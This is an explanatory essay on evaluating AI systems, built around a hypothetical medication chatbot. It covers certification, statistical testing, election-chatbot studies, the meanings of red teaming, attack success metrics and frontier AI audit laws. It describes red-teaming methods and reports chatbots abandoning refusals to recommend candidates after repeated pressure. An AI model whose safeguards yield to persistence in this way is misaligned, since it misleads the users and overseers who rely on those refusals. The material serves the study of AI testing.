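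The Common Criteria also define seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At the lower levels, the laboratory relies mainly on tests and basic documents. At higher levels, it also examines the design and the code in increasing detail, and the top level requires formal mathematical methods. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the firewall more thoroughly, not that it has more security functions.

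A Common Criteria certificate therefore supports a conclusion about a stated product, with stated claims, examined to a stated depth. Benchmark scores have no comparable scale of effort. A model's 2% score on a hacking test could follow a month of skilled elicitation or a single careless prompt. The certificate's weak point is the security target, because the maker can leave out an awkward threat or assume it away. The certificate also applies to only one version of the product, which would be a serious limitation for an assistant whose filters change every week.

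The ISO/IEC 25000 series covers software quality more generally and divides it into characteristics such as reliability, security, usability and maintainability. Evaluators choose measures and acceptable levels for the characteristics that matter to the product's users and owners. Evaluators using this approach on Dosewell might find that its answers are accurate, but that it has long delays on Monday mornings and its text is too small for many older patients. They would conclude that the assistant meets some of its quality requirements and fails others, whereas an accuracy score of 91% would not reflect the delays or the small text.

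IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation during the development of systems, software and hardware. Verification confirms that the product of each development stage meets the requirements for that stage. Validation confirms that the result meets users' needs in its intended use. Suppose Dosewell's specification requires every dose in milligrams. A verifier traces that requirement through the design and the code, runs tests, and confirms that the doses appear in milligrams, so Dosewell passes verification. It fails validation because a validator watches patients use the assistant and finds that people taking liquid medicine measure it by the spoonful and can't use the answer. The standard requires more verification and validation where a failure would do more harm.

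Schwartz and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their scheme, benchmarking can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, and verification and validation can show whether it performs as its vendor claims. They turn to programme evaluation, which studies the effects of a whole intervention in the real world, to learn whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work. A hospital needs that kind of study to find out whether Dosewell leads patients to take their medicines more safely.

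Their paper argues a position without testing how well any of these methods performs, but NIST accepts part of its argument. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that such evaluations cannot meet every objective, and recommends them mainly as a common tool for organisations short of time, expertise or money. The vocabulary is also unsettled. NIST invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

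### Two meanings of "validation"

Imagine that Dosewell's brochure also includes the claim "validated on 1,000 patient questions". A machine learning engineer would probably assume the company held back 1,000 questions from training and used them to choose between versions of the model. This is normal and sensible, but the chosen version's score on those questions isn't independent evidence that it is good. Suppose the company tries 20 versions, each of which would answer 90% of all such questions correctly. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, just by luck. Real versions tend to miss the same questions, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but engineers still keep a separate set of questions, called the test set, to measure the chosen version.

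A medical device specialist would read the same sentence as a claim that Dosewell is fit for its intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this difference in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency notes that the AI community often uses "validation" to mean data curation or tuning. US device regulations define it as confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that a product can consistently meet the requirements for a specific intended use. The FDA keeps the legal meaning and advises companies not to use the word for training and tuning when they apply to market a device.

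It then defines "development" as training, tuning and the checks made during tuning, which AI developers often call internal testing, and "test data" as only the data used for verification and validation. The regulations that FDA cites also require design validation to include tests of production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. Testing a model by itself on held-out questions would not meet that requirement, however many questions were used.

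This is a good solution for one kind of document, because a reviewer who follows the guidance can tell from the word whether a company is describing how it built a device or offering evidence that the device works. But the guidance is a non-binding draft, and FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned publications. It has no effect on research papers or on brochures for products that FDA doesn't regulate, so a buyer who sees the word "validated" there still has to ask what the company did. A rule that FDA issued in 2024 would also move the legal definition, by replacing most of the relevant regulations with ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, from February 2026. The agency considers the requirements substantially similar and said it would update the guidance's references to match.

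### What 300 clean answers prove

If evaluators put 300 questions to the finished assistant and find no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. With independent trials and a true chance *p* of a harmful answer, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%. A higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

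At 400 questions a day, a 0.99% failure rate would mean almost four harmful answers daily. The hospital might reasonably ask for a rate below 0.1%. To support that claim with the same confidence, the evaluators would need 2,995 trials without a failure, the smallest *n* for which (1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05. Three hundred trials are far too few, because an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would still complete them without a failure 22% of the time.

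Good products can also fail the longer test. If Dosewell's true rate were 0.05%, half of what the hospital allows, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. The hospital could agree in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The parties should choose the rule before the test starts, because a company that plans on 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then keeps going is no longer running the test it described.

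The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluators wrote 30 questions and asked each one ten times, and Dosewell always repeated its first answer, they would have 30 independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound would rise to about 9.5%. The bound also rises if the marker misses harmful answers. If an automated judge misses one in five, the upper bound for 300 answers marked harmless is about 1.2%.

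Above all, the bound holds only for the kind of input that the evaluators sampled. If they randomly sampled questions that adult patients asked in English, they have learned nothing about parents asking in Spanish about a child's dose, and little about attackers, who choose questions they expect to cause failures. The old trials may also not apply after a substantial change to the model or its filters.

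### Seven chatbots and a disputed object

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Square Group to test seven chatbots and AI search tools with real voters' questions. NPR reported the October results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

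Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface software developers use to connect their own programs to a model. The company argued that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Neither side needed to dispute any of the answers. If a third of Claude's answers through the API were wrong, that error rate describes Claude as the API supplied it. Voters who use the Claude website get the model with the instructions and protections that Anthropic adds there, and the error rate there could be lower, higher or the same. The choice of what to test also affects the overall error rate. If each of the seven tools answered the same number of questions, removing Claude would cut that rate from 13.9% to about 10.7%.

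IFPG replied with the right kind of evidence, because comparing the two routes bears directly on the objection. But the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't tell how many questions it covered or who marked the answers. Anthropic's objection also has a gap. Bot Mutiny's example is a set of registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A safeguard against harmful content would not obviously correct a wrong date, though an instruction to check official sources might. Someone could settle the matter with a fairly small test, putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and hiding the source of each answer from the markers. About 170 questions per version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of one in three and one in five.

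The object of a test can also change while the test is running. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search stopped giving written summaries and began returning only lists of links around early February 2026, partway through a study of voters' questions. An average across the whole period would not accurately describe either version that voters used. NIST avoids some of this confusion in its ARIA programme by including the access route in its definition of the object, which is an application that NIST tests through API access (NIST, 2025).

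Two studies of the same object can still reach different figures because they count different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. IFPG's 13.9% covers inaccurate and outdated answers. An answer that gives the correct deadline but omits the identification a voter must bring could count as a failure in the first study and a success in IFPG's.

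NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the reporters had said they were in a hurry. OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That would be a strong objection to an estimate of how chatbots usually behave, but NPR's method was a reasonable test of whether the refusals hold, because testing a safeguard requires putting pressure on it. Anthropic pointed out that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. That figure helps to show how many people might encounter the problem, but it does not measure how often Claude's refusals fail.

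## What red teaming is to the military, security teams and AI developers

NPR's reporters kept pressing chatbots that had declined to recommend candidates, and many AI developers would call that red teaming. Army planners use the same term for questioning the assumptions behind a plan, and a bank's security team uses it for test break-ins at the bank. The later meanings grew out of the military one, but they differ from it in what is examined, how it is examined and what the work produces.

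### Challenging a plan

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

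Armed forces now use "red teaming" to mean much more than playing the enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better decision or produce a more robust product. The handbook reserves "red cell" for a group that takes an adversary's viewpoint, and warns that people often confuse the two terms.

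A military red team starts with a draft plan and the evidence behind it. Its members check whether the planners stopped looking for information too early, read the evidence to fit what they already believed, or ignored ways the plan could fail. They then give the commander a critique and alternatives. The handbook suggests that red teaming might have led to a sounder analysis before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Chilcot inquiry found that the British government had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty.

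Formal red teams take time to set up, so the handbook also encourages staff to use quick versions of the techniques in their daily work. This is hard to reconcile with the word "independent", since people are poor at spotting their own blind spots.

The US Army has had trouble keeping up red teaming. In 2021 it stopped funding the school that taught it, and War on the Rocks reports that the Army named no successor. In September 2024 the Army's records listed only 235 red-team positions. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) wants trained red-team members to take part throughout planning, down to battalion level, instead of appearing briefly in war games. Oren supports the claim that red teams improve plans mainly with doctrine, interviews and historical examples, such as the deception before the Normandy landings, and doesn't compare similar plans made with and without a red team.

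Such a team could have started working for Dosewell's maker before anyone wrote software. It might have asked whether patients needed a chatbot at all, or what would happen to those who stopped phoning the pharmacist.

### Imitating an attacker

Security teams took over the military practice of playing the adversary and used it to test an organisation's defences. Their customers often confuse red teaming with penetration testing, in which skilled testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in a system or one of its components. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* notes that penetration testers work within set limits on time, resources and skills.

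Red teams also exploit weaknesses, but CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says they differ by imitating a specific adversary or type of adversary. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, written with British security firms, adds that the attack should aim to evade detection and test the defenders. The team may also manipulate staff, which is called social engineering. NIST uses *red team exercise* for an assessment of an organisation's security capabilities as well as its systems.

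Suppose Dosewell's maker buys both services. The penetration testers receive a list of servers, spend two weeks examining them with the staff's knowledge, and report nine weaknesses. The red team receives a scenario in which a criminal group wants patients' records. It agrees rules of engagement with the company, such as which systems it must leave alone. It needs to find only one way in. It reaches the records on the sixth day, and the defenders notice three days later.

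The company has learned from the red team that a thief could have had three days with its patients' records before anyone noticed. It could not have learned this from the list of nine weaknesses. But the red team may have found just two weaknesses, so a buyer who counted faults would think it had done a worse job.

### A legal duty for banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial companies to run this kind of exercise, which it calls "threat-led penetration testing". It defines the exercise as a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red team) test" that mimics the methods of real attackers. Deloitte's *Is threat led penetration testing the new penetration testing* reports that the name has caused confusion, because the exercise has little in common with an ordinary penetration test.

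Under Article 26 (reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*), authorities select which companies must carry out a test at least every three years. Each test must cover several or all of the company's critical or important functions and run on the live systems that support them. The authority can ask for tests more or less often, depending on the company's risks.

The red team attacks, and the company's own defenders, the blue team, try to stop it. According to Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *What is Threat Led Penetration Testing and why does DORA require it?*, most people at the company don't know that a test is under way, whereas in an ordinary penetration test they do. The detailed rules that the European Union (2025) adopted follow TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for red-team tests.

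DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26*, a practitioner's guide, sets out the timetable. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks and delivers its report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks, the blue team must write its own report and the two teams must do "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together to learn from the exercise.

A bank that has completed a DORA test can therefore tell its customers that the attackers had at least three months, the systems were real, and most of the staff had no warning. Customers can't learn any of this from the word "red-teamed" in Dosewell's brochure. However, a bank can complete the test without having kept the attackers out.

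### Getting a model to misbehave

AI developers took the term from security, but their red teams usually attack by talking to the model. The testers start with a model or a finished product and some idea of what it should never do. They write messages meant to make it do that, read the replies, and adjust their messages. The developer gets the transcripts, which it can use to train the model further, and often the success rate of the attacks.

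Two papers from 2022 established the main ways of red teaming language models, both described in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. With limited time for each task, some workers kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. At DeepMind, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, while a classifier flagged offensive replies. This was much faster, but the classifier was trained on an existing dataset and covered only certain kinds of offence. The models tested in both papers are now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest, but developers still have to choose between the two methods. Human testers are slow and favour easy targets, while automated testing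 is fast but misses harms that its graders can't recognise.

Researchers later assembled sets of attacks that anyone could run. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used sets. AdvBench (2023) has 500 attack strings and defines harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints. HarmBench (2024) has about 2,400 test cases and a fixed list of harms, including violence and self-harm. In Anthropic's set, harm is whatever human raters judged harmful. A model could do well on one set and badly on another simply because the sets define harm differently.

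Developers have also let the public test their models. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, visitors tested eight language models at an event co-hosted by the White House. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. More than 2,000 volunteers took part, including novices and children, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). A crowd like this has a wider range of experience than most companies' internal teams, but short sessions again favour attacks that work quickly.

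"AI red teaming" can also mean that an AI system does the attacking. If a security firm uses an AI agent to attack a hospital's network and test the hospital's defences, it is red teaming the hospital. If a developer runs the same agent on a practice network to find out how well it can hack, the developer is testing the agent, and the exercise is a capability evaluation. In DeepMind's experiment, the attacker and the target were both language models. A headline such as "AI red team breaches network" could describe several arrangements, so a reader needs to know which party the testers wanted to learn about.

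### The definition in an American order

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities ...". It said this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that "most often" dedicated teams carry it out using adversarial methods. The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

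The words "often" and "most often" made almost everything in the order's definition optional except structured testing for flaws. A developer's ordinary quality testers could have met it without imitating an adversary. By contrast, DORA requires European banks to test live systems without telling most of their staff. But the definition was only a starting point, as the order also required the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to produce detailed guidelines within 270 days. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. The EU's AI Act uses another term, "adversarial testing".

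CSET, the Georgetown research group, objects to a narrower usage that treats red teaming as writing clever prompts. It considers this closer to software stress-testing than to security red teaming. The narrow usage also leaves out AI systems that don't take written instructions, and attacks such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data. Dosewell might refuse every dangerous question while a thief copied patients' records through a connected program. CSET wants a shared definition that covers both safety and security, and points out that some companies already work more broadly. Google's red team, for instance, also tests for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

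Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises described as red teaming, involving models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and the event at DEF CON. They also reviewed 104 research papers and public comments sent to NIST about the order. They found no agreement on what red teams should look for, who should do the work, what resources they should have or what they should report. Only three of the six exercises produced public examples of the harmful behaviour. None led a developer to withhold its model, and the public reports were often too vague to show whether the developers had fixed the problems.

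The researchers conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people without protecting them much. The six cases support a complaint about poor reporting, but they are weaker evidence that the work itself was ineffective, because in every case the red team found harmful behaviour that other methods seemed to have missed. A developer that fixes such faults does not need to withhold the model.

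The review of papers probably overstates the confusion about what "red teaming" means. Feffer and colleagues also searched for "jailbreak", the term for getting round a model's safeguards, and included those papers because the techniques were similar, so some of the 104 papers may not have been presented as red teaming. The six exercises came from company reports and news stories, so they can't show how common each practice was, and they date from the first years of the field.

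### What practitioners mean by it

Two groups of researchers have asked practitioners about red teaming. In one study, *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, including red teamers, engineers, product managers and academics. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. People at firms that sell red teaming said they act as hackers would, looking for weaknesses in systems. Those at technology companies talked more about judging how a system and its users respond. A risk management expert compared the work to moderating online content before it appears.

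Their daily work was often narrower than these definitions suggest. One participant worked on a four-person team at a social media company. Each member monitored a list of assigned keywords, and the team never discussed anything beyond the lists. Some people both attacked a system and recommended the fixes, which makes it hard to keep red and blue teams separate. Another participant's managers wanted the blue team to win, so they were furious when the red team's attacks succeeded and ordered it to stop.

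Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or used datasets for red teaming. Twenty described red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts, and valued a high success rate and a wide variety of attacks. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, and measured accuracy against examples that people had already labelled. Only three of the 22 worked on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, although a patient using Dosewell would usually send more than one message.

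The two groups differed most over automation. Eleven of the 15 people in Ren and colleagues' main round of interviews avoided relying on automated tools, which they found poorly suited to their needs. Many of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study favoured automated search. This is unsurprising, since they were recruited through public datasets and research papers, and 15 were doctoral students. Neither sample can show what most red teamers think, but together they help explain why a developer's safety staff and an academic might disagree about whether a product has been red-teamed at all.

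### Security, strategy and labour

Three recent papers propose ways to organize the field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which treats AI red teaming as a branch of security, argues that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether or not it runs through the AI. It draws on a comparison of 69 papers on security red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or settling the terms of an attack beforehand, as security teams do.

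The paper also presents the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. For example, software engineers can usually fix a flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many known weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix. The paper argues in response that security teams already live with some flaws they can't repair, and add other layers of defence to protect their systems.

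That is a good reply when there is an attacker, but it helps less when a patient asks Dosewell an innocent question and gets the wrong dose. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* does advise teams to consult psychologists and other experts on harms to users, but imitating an adversary is an odd way to look for failures that happen without one.

Majumdar and colleagues want to return to something like the military meaning. They propose that red teams challenge a project at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the product's field would work alongside engineers. The team would examine the company's incentives and decisions as well as its model.

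This would catch mistakes that prompting cannot reveal. But "red-teamed" would become even less informative by itself, because it could refer to an afternoon's discussion of a business plan or to months of attacks on a finished product. Any company that adopted the proposal would need to say which stages its red team had examined.

In an essay first posted in December 2024, Gillespie and colleagues focus on who does red teaming and whose values they apply. They compare it to the early years of content moderation on social media, when engineers often decided by instinct what counted as harmful and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Companies may hand the work to contractors abroad, where it is harder to enforce protections for workers who spend their days reading disturbing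 material.

The essay presents no new data, but it gets some support from interviews by Ren and colleagues, who found that distressing work fell disproportionately on marginalised groups. These conditions also affect the results. A team whose members share a language and a background will miss harms they don't recognise, and workers paid for each successful attack have good reason to repeat an easy one.

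### What an attack success rate measures

Many red teams now report an attack success rate. Despite the name, this is often the share of forbidden requests that worked at least once, not the share of attempts that worked. The two figures can be very different.

Suppose testers have 100 requests that Dosewell should refuse, and each attempt at a request has an independent 5% chance of success. If they try each request once, the expected success rate is 5%. If they try each request ten times and count it as a success when any attempt works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 100 attempts per request, it is over 99%. Dosewell is equally safe in all three cases, and the rate rises only because the attacker is more persistent.

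A reader also cannot work out the ten-attempt rate from an average of 5%, because that rate depends on how the successes are spread across the requests.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Success rate with one attempt | Success rate with any of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all 100 requests | 5% | 40% |
| 50% for ten requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for five requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

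In the first row, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get Dosewell to answer any question. The last row shows five faults that occur reliably, which Dosewell's maker can look for and fix.

Differences in how attempts are counted have distorted published comparisons of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, examines a study by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The study used one final response per request for the older attack, but generated 392 for the new one and had an automated scorer pick the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. When the Microsoft researchers repeated the experiment on two models, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20%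 under most of the settings that the new attack varied, and the large gains appeared when they counted the best of many attempts.

They conclude that a comparison of success rates must meet two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which rules out comparing one attempt with 392. Each rate must also measure its quantity validly, which depends on the requests and on whoever judges the replies. One study's 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. The researchers thought that complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities.

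The judge is often another language model, and its mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. In the paper's example, attacks on each of two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other.

Wrongly flagged replies inflate the measured success rate much more when testers make repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies and its errors were independent, a version of Dosewell that never gave a harmful answer would still have an any-of-ten success rate of about 40%. Checking the flagged replies by hand would quickly expose the problem.

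*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that a success rate describes a particular session and may not be reproducible, which is a problem for an auditor. It also proposes separate rates for attacks that fit a product's purpose and attacks that don't, with a bank's chatbot as the example. To compare Dosewell with a rival, a buyer would need both products tested on the same relevant requests, with the same number of attempts and the same counting rule, and would need to know the judge's error rates on each.

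A red team that isn't trying to measure anything can do useful work without any of this. The Microsoft researchers exempt exercises meant to show that a failure is possible. If a tester gets Dosewell to recommend a fatal dose once, its maker has a fault to fix, whatever the attack's success rate.

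## How frontier AI laws and pledges define outside checks

A company that hires its own red team can decide what the team attacks, how much time it has and what to publish. Governments have begun to set some of these terms for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their laws and agreements use "audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "adversarial testing" for checks that differ in almost every respect.

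The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which lawyers usually call SB 315, is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create two separate federal checks. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act has its own terms.

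SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act deal with catastrophic risk and define it in nearly the same way. In Illinois, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or by evading human control. Giving a thousand hospital patients the wrong dose would not count. Even if the developer that supplies Dosewell's language model got an excellent audit report in Illinois, the hospital's pharmacist would learn nothing from it about Dosewell's doses.

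### The texts compared

| Check | Object | Criterion | Examiner | Access | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 audit | A large developer's compliance | Section 10 of the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | "Materials reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Signed report, published with redactions | Fines for skipping the audit or breaking the framework |
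| FRONTIER Act "compliance audit" | A large developer's compliance | The developer's own framework | As in Illinois | Materials, records, staff and systems | As in Illinois | Fines for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act "assessment" | A very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | The model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | An organisation with a federal licence | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Report at least every six months | Recommended fixes and, in an emergency, a possible suspension |
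| White House accord | A company's internal controls | Whether they work | An independent "auditor or evaluator" | No terms reported | Reports to a committee of the board | None in law |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Whatever the developer asks outsiders to evaluate | None set for the evaluator | Any third party the developer uses | The developer decides | A summary of outsiders' involvement | The developer must publish the summary |
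| EU "conformity assessment" | A high-risk AI system | The AI Act's requirements for such systems | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Technical documentation, among other things | A declaration and sometimes a certificate | The provider may sell the system in the EU |
| EU "model evaluation" | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | State-of-the-art methods, with no pass mark | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Not fixed by the Act | Documentation for the regulator | The developer must reduce the risks |

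The access terms could affect what an auditor finds. In Illinois, the auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, along with other necessary materials. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. If the auditor wanted to interview engineers or try out the model, the developer might argue that neither counts as "materials". The FRONTIER Act would prevent that argument by adding records, personnel and systems to what the auditor can access.

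The two texts also differ in how much of the report officials can see. Under the Illinois Act, a developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and send the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it, for instance to protect trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact the public copy of a compliance audit but require it to send the unredacted audit to the Commerce Department.

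### What Illinois wants audited

Within weeks of the vote, law firms explained SB 315 to their clients and described noticeably different audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations", which suggests all of them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly refers to deviations from "statutory requirements". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) refers to an "annual compliance audit".

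Other summaries focus on the model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations", and DLA Piper (2026) refers to third-party audits of AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an entry in a database of technology laws, classifies the duty as a "testing requirement". A summary from the technology vendor Carahsoft instead limits the audit to the developer's frontier AI framework, its published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

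The Act settles most of this. Section 10(d) requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, review it every year, and publish a report when it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Carahsoft's description is therefore too narrow. Skadden's is too broad, because the duties to report safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers appear in other sections.

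A developer can widen or narrow its own audit by choosing what to put in its framework. Suppose it takes nine days to report a serious incident to the state, although Section 15 gives it 72 hours. The developer has broken the law, but the annual auditor has no clear duty to report the breach. If the developer had repeated the 72-hour deadline in its framework, the delay would also violate the framework, and the auditor would have to consider it.

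The drafters may have been unsure what the audit should cover. Section 17 lets developers meet the Illinois requirements by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if that rule requires independent audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". This implies that an Illinois audit covers incident reporting, which Section 10(d) doesn't mention. The clause that creates the duty should normally prevail over a clause about federal equivalents, but Illinois could remove the doubt by amending either one.

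Crowell & Moring's wording could cause a more practical misunderstanding. The auditor must check whether the developer assessed its models' risks as it promised in its framework, but needn't repeat the tests or decide whether the models are safe. The auditor's report must also include a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. A demanding auditor could use that requirement to write at length about weak safeguards, but the Act sets no standard for judging controls.

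### Which auditing standards

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the Illinois General Assembly did not define. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements, but an AI auditor could reasonably argue for using accountants' assurance rules or ISO's guidelines on management systems instead.

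WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that before the law passed, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told a committee on May 13 that nothing in the bill would prevent "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Amendments the following week clarified who could be an auditor and what the audit report should contain. Ninia Linero of the technology industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Curran became a co-sponsor, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

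None of the established auditing rules explain how to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. This matters less for this audit than TechNet suggests in its objection, because the auditor checks the developer against Section 10 and the developer's own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to have an outside test before every release, an auditor can look for the test reports without knowing how to design such a test.

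The missing standards matter more for how thoroughly the auditor has to check. Suppose a framework requires a senior safety officer to approve every major internal use of a new model. As with the certifier's sample of Dosewell's test records, an auditor who checks only a few approvals could easily miss gaps that a more thorough one would find. Either auditor could report that the developer had "substantially complied", a term the Act also leaves undefined. Accountants would have to tell readers whether they were giving reasonable or limited assurance, but SB 315 requires only a description of the method and the information reviewed.

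Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't clearly prevent a consultancy from designing a developer's controls one year and auditing them the next. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved and explain how the auditor manages them, so readers might learn of such an arrangement there.

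A compliance audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation. Publishing a promise to run six named tests with two outside laboratories is therefore riskier than promising "appropriate" tests, because the specific promise is easier to break. SB 315 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set the thresholds. Publication limits the problem to some extent, since critics can point out that a framework is empty, but the auditor has no clear duty to do so.

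### Passing on compliance and failing on adequacy

The FRONTIER Act tries to solve this problem by separating two checks. A "compliance audit" examines whether a developer follows its own published framework, while an "assessment" examines whether that framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. The bill uses "assessment" much more narrowly than usual, only for a review by a licensed "independent verification organization". What engineers call "verification" is closer to the bill's audit.

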